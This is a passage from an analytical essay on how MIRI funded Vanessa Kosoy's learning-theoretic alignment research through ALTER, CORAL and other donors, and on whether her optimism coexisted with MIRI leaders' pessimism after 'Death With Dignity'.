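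MIRI reported yearly expenses of $5.4 million to $7.7 million for 2019–2023. If MIRI had provided the whole $400,000, that would have been about 5% to 7% of its spending. An equal share among the five funders would be $80,000, or 1% to 1.5%. The real share could be well above or below that, but the limit is firmer for 2023 because MIRI's grants to all recipients that year totaled $318,000, less than 5% of its spending. For comparison, according to ProPublica, one MIRI employee earned $599,902 in 2021, about one and a half times what Kosoy's group later spent in a year.

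MIRI could easily afford to support Kosoy while carrying out its own plans. It received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, and at the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years.

### ALTER in Israel and CORAL in the United States

Kosoy's research gradually gained support from other institutions. David Manheim began setting up ALTER in Israel in 2021. It works on several risks to humanity's future, including pandemics, and has campaigned for the Israeli government to iodize salt. In mid-2022, ALTER announced that it had money to hire a mathematician to work on Kosoy's agenda. The money came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

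FTX went bankrupt that November. ALTER had received $320,000 from the Future Fund and returned most of it, according to EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*. ALTER (2023) reported that the work of the researcher it hired had been less successful than hoped, and that Kosoy planned to give future researchers more guidance and to understand their concrete plans before hiring them. By then ALTER had been promised money from a donor lottery to replace what it had lost.

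At the end of 2023, ALTER reported that a new project in the United States was managing the money for this post and had hired Gergely Szűcs. The project's sponsor was AshGro, a charity that provides a legal and financial home for other people's projects. ALTER supported the project but described it as independent, though their similar names make the two easy to confuse. The project's donation page, *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, lists Szűcs and Appel as employees, Kosoy as the research manager and Manheim as the operations manager. The page was later titled *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project*, so CORAL is the American project renamed, not a branch of ALTER, the Israeli association.

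ALTER, the Israeli association, kept a role in the research. Kosoy sits on its board. It received $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for learning theory and mathematical alignment, enough to fund the group's work for about nine and a half months at $400,000 a year, and considered passing some of this money to the American project. On her profile, Kosoy writes that her doctoral research at the Technion and her research for CORAL and ALTER "are one and the same". She no longer lists MIRI among her affiliations.

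### The fate of the agent foundations team

MIRI's own theorists were more exposed to its change of strategy. In 2023, someone who supported another MIRI research team wrote that the agent foundations work had "stuttered" as the team went remote and its members changed, but had never stopped. MIRI still reported Garrabrant and Demski as employees for 2024, which is consistent with the team leaving in the middle of that year. It is unclear whether the team's members founded their own institution.

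Garrabrant and Demski were research associates alongside Kosoy in 2015, but later joined the staff and came to depend on MIRI for their jobs. Kosoy remained an associate and found other funders, so she had less to lose when MIRI moved away from research.

### No sign-off required

Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed Bensinger's April 2022 reply about "Death With Dignity", in which he wrote that MIRI strongly favoured researchers building their own models and doing the work that made sense to them. He said their choices of direction "don't require sign-off from Eliezer or Nate", and that MIRI did not dictate how likely they should think a catastrophe was or what attitude they should take to it.

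The rule covered what researchers worked on and believed, not what MIRI funded. In the same reply, Bensinger wrote that MIRI's research leaders would keep making the organization's decisions in line with their own pessimism. So a researcher could pursue an unpopular idea without asking Yudkowsky, but the leaders could still spend less on research as a whole, which is roughly what happened to the agent foundations team.

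An organization that pressed people to conform might publish the same rule, so what happened to people who disagreed is better evidence. That same month, Kosoy complained publicly that MIRI had been too keen on logic, and MIRI's money was apparently still supporting her more than a year later. Thiergart publicly objected to the new strategy in January 2024, and MIRI paid her $219,947 that year. Neither case looks like retaliation, though two cases can't rule out subtler pressure.

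### Did they disagree about the same claim?

These views may have coexisted because Kosoy was hopeful about developing a theory, while MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about solving alignment in time. Most of their published statements fit this explanation, so neither side had to concede as much as the words "optimist" and "pessimist" suggest.

This explanation accounts for much of the disagreement, but not all of it. It would fail if one side had directly denied what the other asserted, and Yudkowsky came close to doing so when he urged people to enhance their intelligence instead of looking for a clever theory. Kosoy's reported 30% chance of success is also hard to reconcile with the leaders' pessimism, because it seems to take timing into account.

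Someone who thinks a theory will arrive too late has little reason to fund it merely because it might be correct, so that possibility doesn't explain Kosoy's funding. Yudkowsky told her that she had misdescribed his position, but nothing in their exchanges suggests that her funding depended on agreeing with him.

### Long shots at a low price

MIRI may have paid for Kosoy's work without expecting it to succeed. Explaining the general reasoning in 2023, Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares saw no strategy with a "macroscopic probability of saving the world", and that the most promising of the remaining strategies were very diverse and tended to contradict or sidestep MIRI's own assumptions. He added that some things were still worth trying for their expected value, and that many of them involved encouraging people outside MIRI to try lots of approaches. Kosoy, an outside researcher with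 an unusual programme, fits this description well.

A research programme with a low chance of success can still be worth funding when human survival is at stake. If spending $80,000 on one raises humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000, and eight billion people are alive, the money saves 80,000 lives on average, at a dollar each.

But the same arithmetic would justify almost any alignment project that does no harm, so MIRI must have had another reason to choose this one. It probably thought the mathematics was good, since it had praised both optimal estimators and infra-Bayesianism. The explanation also fits the later payments better than the first ones. MIRI was expanding its research team and hoped for progress when it made Kosoy a paid associate, and it may have continued the arrangement later simply because it cost little.

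MIRI's funding for Kosoy seems to have outlasted "Death With Dignity". Had it ended as soon as MIRI's leaders despaired, that would have counted strongly against the explanation that MIRI likes to back long shots. No payment is visible for 2024, but this is weaker evidence against the explanation because an earlier grant might have covered that year. The departure of the agent foundations team is harder to reconcile with it, although a team on the payroll costs more than one outside grant. MIRI reported about $467,000 in pay for Garrabrant and Demski in 2024, more than Kosoy's whole group spent in a year.

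If this explanation is right, the researchers face little pressure to conform, because a funder who backs several long shots wants them to think differently from one another.

### Distance and other funders

Kosoy worked in Israel, was never a MIRI employee and had four other funders by the time of her application. If MIRI had withdrawn its money, she would probably have had to cut back rather than stop. AshGro and Manheim also handled the administration that MIRI would have done for an employee.

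But much of this independence came late. She criticized MIRI's emphasis on logic in April 2022, before ALTER's first researcher had started work and more than a year before the American project existed. Her distance from the Berkeley office and her grant from the Long-Term Future Fund might explain why she felt free to speak then, but the new institutions can't.

Thiergart, for example, disagreed openly while on MIRI's payroll, which suggests that Kosoy didn't need distance from MIRI to do the same. The distance was not a sign of hostility either. While Kosoy was on its board, ALTER hosted a closed question-and-answer session with Yudkowsky for 20 people when he visited Israel. Having several funders probably did more to keep her research going than to protect her right to disagree.

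Apart from ARIA, Kosoy's funders belong to the same small community of donors who worry about existential risk, and that community's opinions could influence several of them at once. The loss of the FTX money showed how fragile such funding can be. But none of the updates from ALTER describes a funder asking Kosoy to change her views or agenda.

### Who left, and who was never central

Perhaps the two views never had to coexist at the centre of MIRI, because people with hopes like Kosoy's either left or were never there. Kosoy had no role in setting strategy, and Bourgon already called her work "separate" in 2016. The agent foundations team left within months of MIRI's announcement that research was no longer its priority.

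Kosoy became a MIRI associate in 2015, years before its leaders gave up on solving alignment in time, and stayed one. This timing is evidence against the idea that MIRI kept her in a peripheral role because of her optimism. Her work was also more central to MIRI's research than her title suggests, since MIRI presented it to a major funder as some of its best.

It is harder to judge whether hopeful people left MIRI more often than others did. MIRI was not hopeful about the agent foundations team's work, but the team itself may have felt differently. We would need to compare the opinions of those who left with the opinions of those who stayed, but the 2021 survey was anonymous. Bensinger's remark about his more optimistic colleagues shows that some hopeful people were still at MIRI in early 2024. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy suspected that MIRI had recruited many of its staff partly for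 their optimism about solving alignment, and wondered whether they could adapt to policy work.

Nobody has published an account of being pushed out for being too hopeful. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because former colleagues may prefer not to criticize each other in public. People can also feel discouraged without any pressure to conform. In the 2022 discussion of "Death With Dignity", one participant said that Yudkowsky had left some people feeling "hung out to dry" by dismissing most other approaches without advising them on what to do instead.
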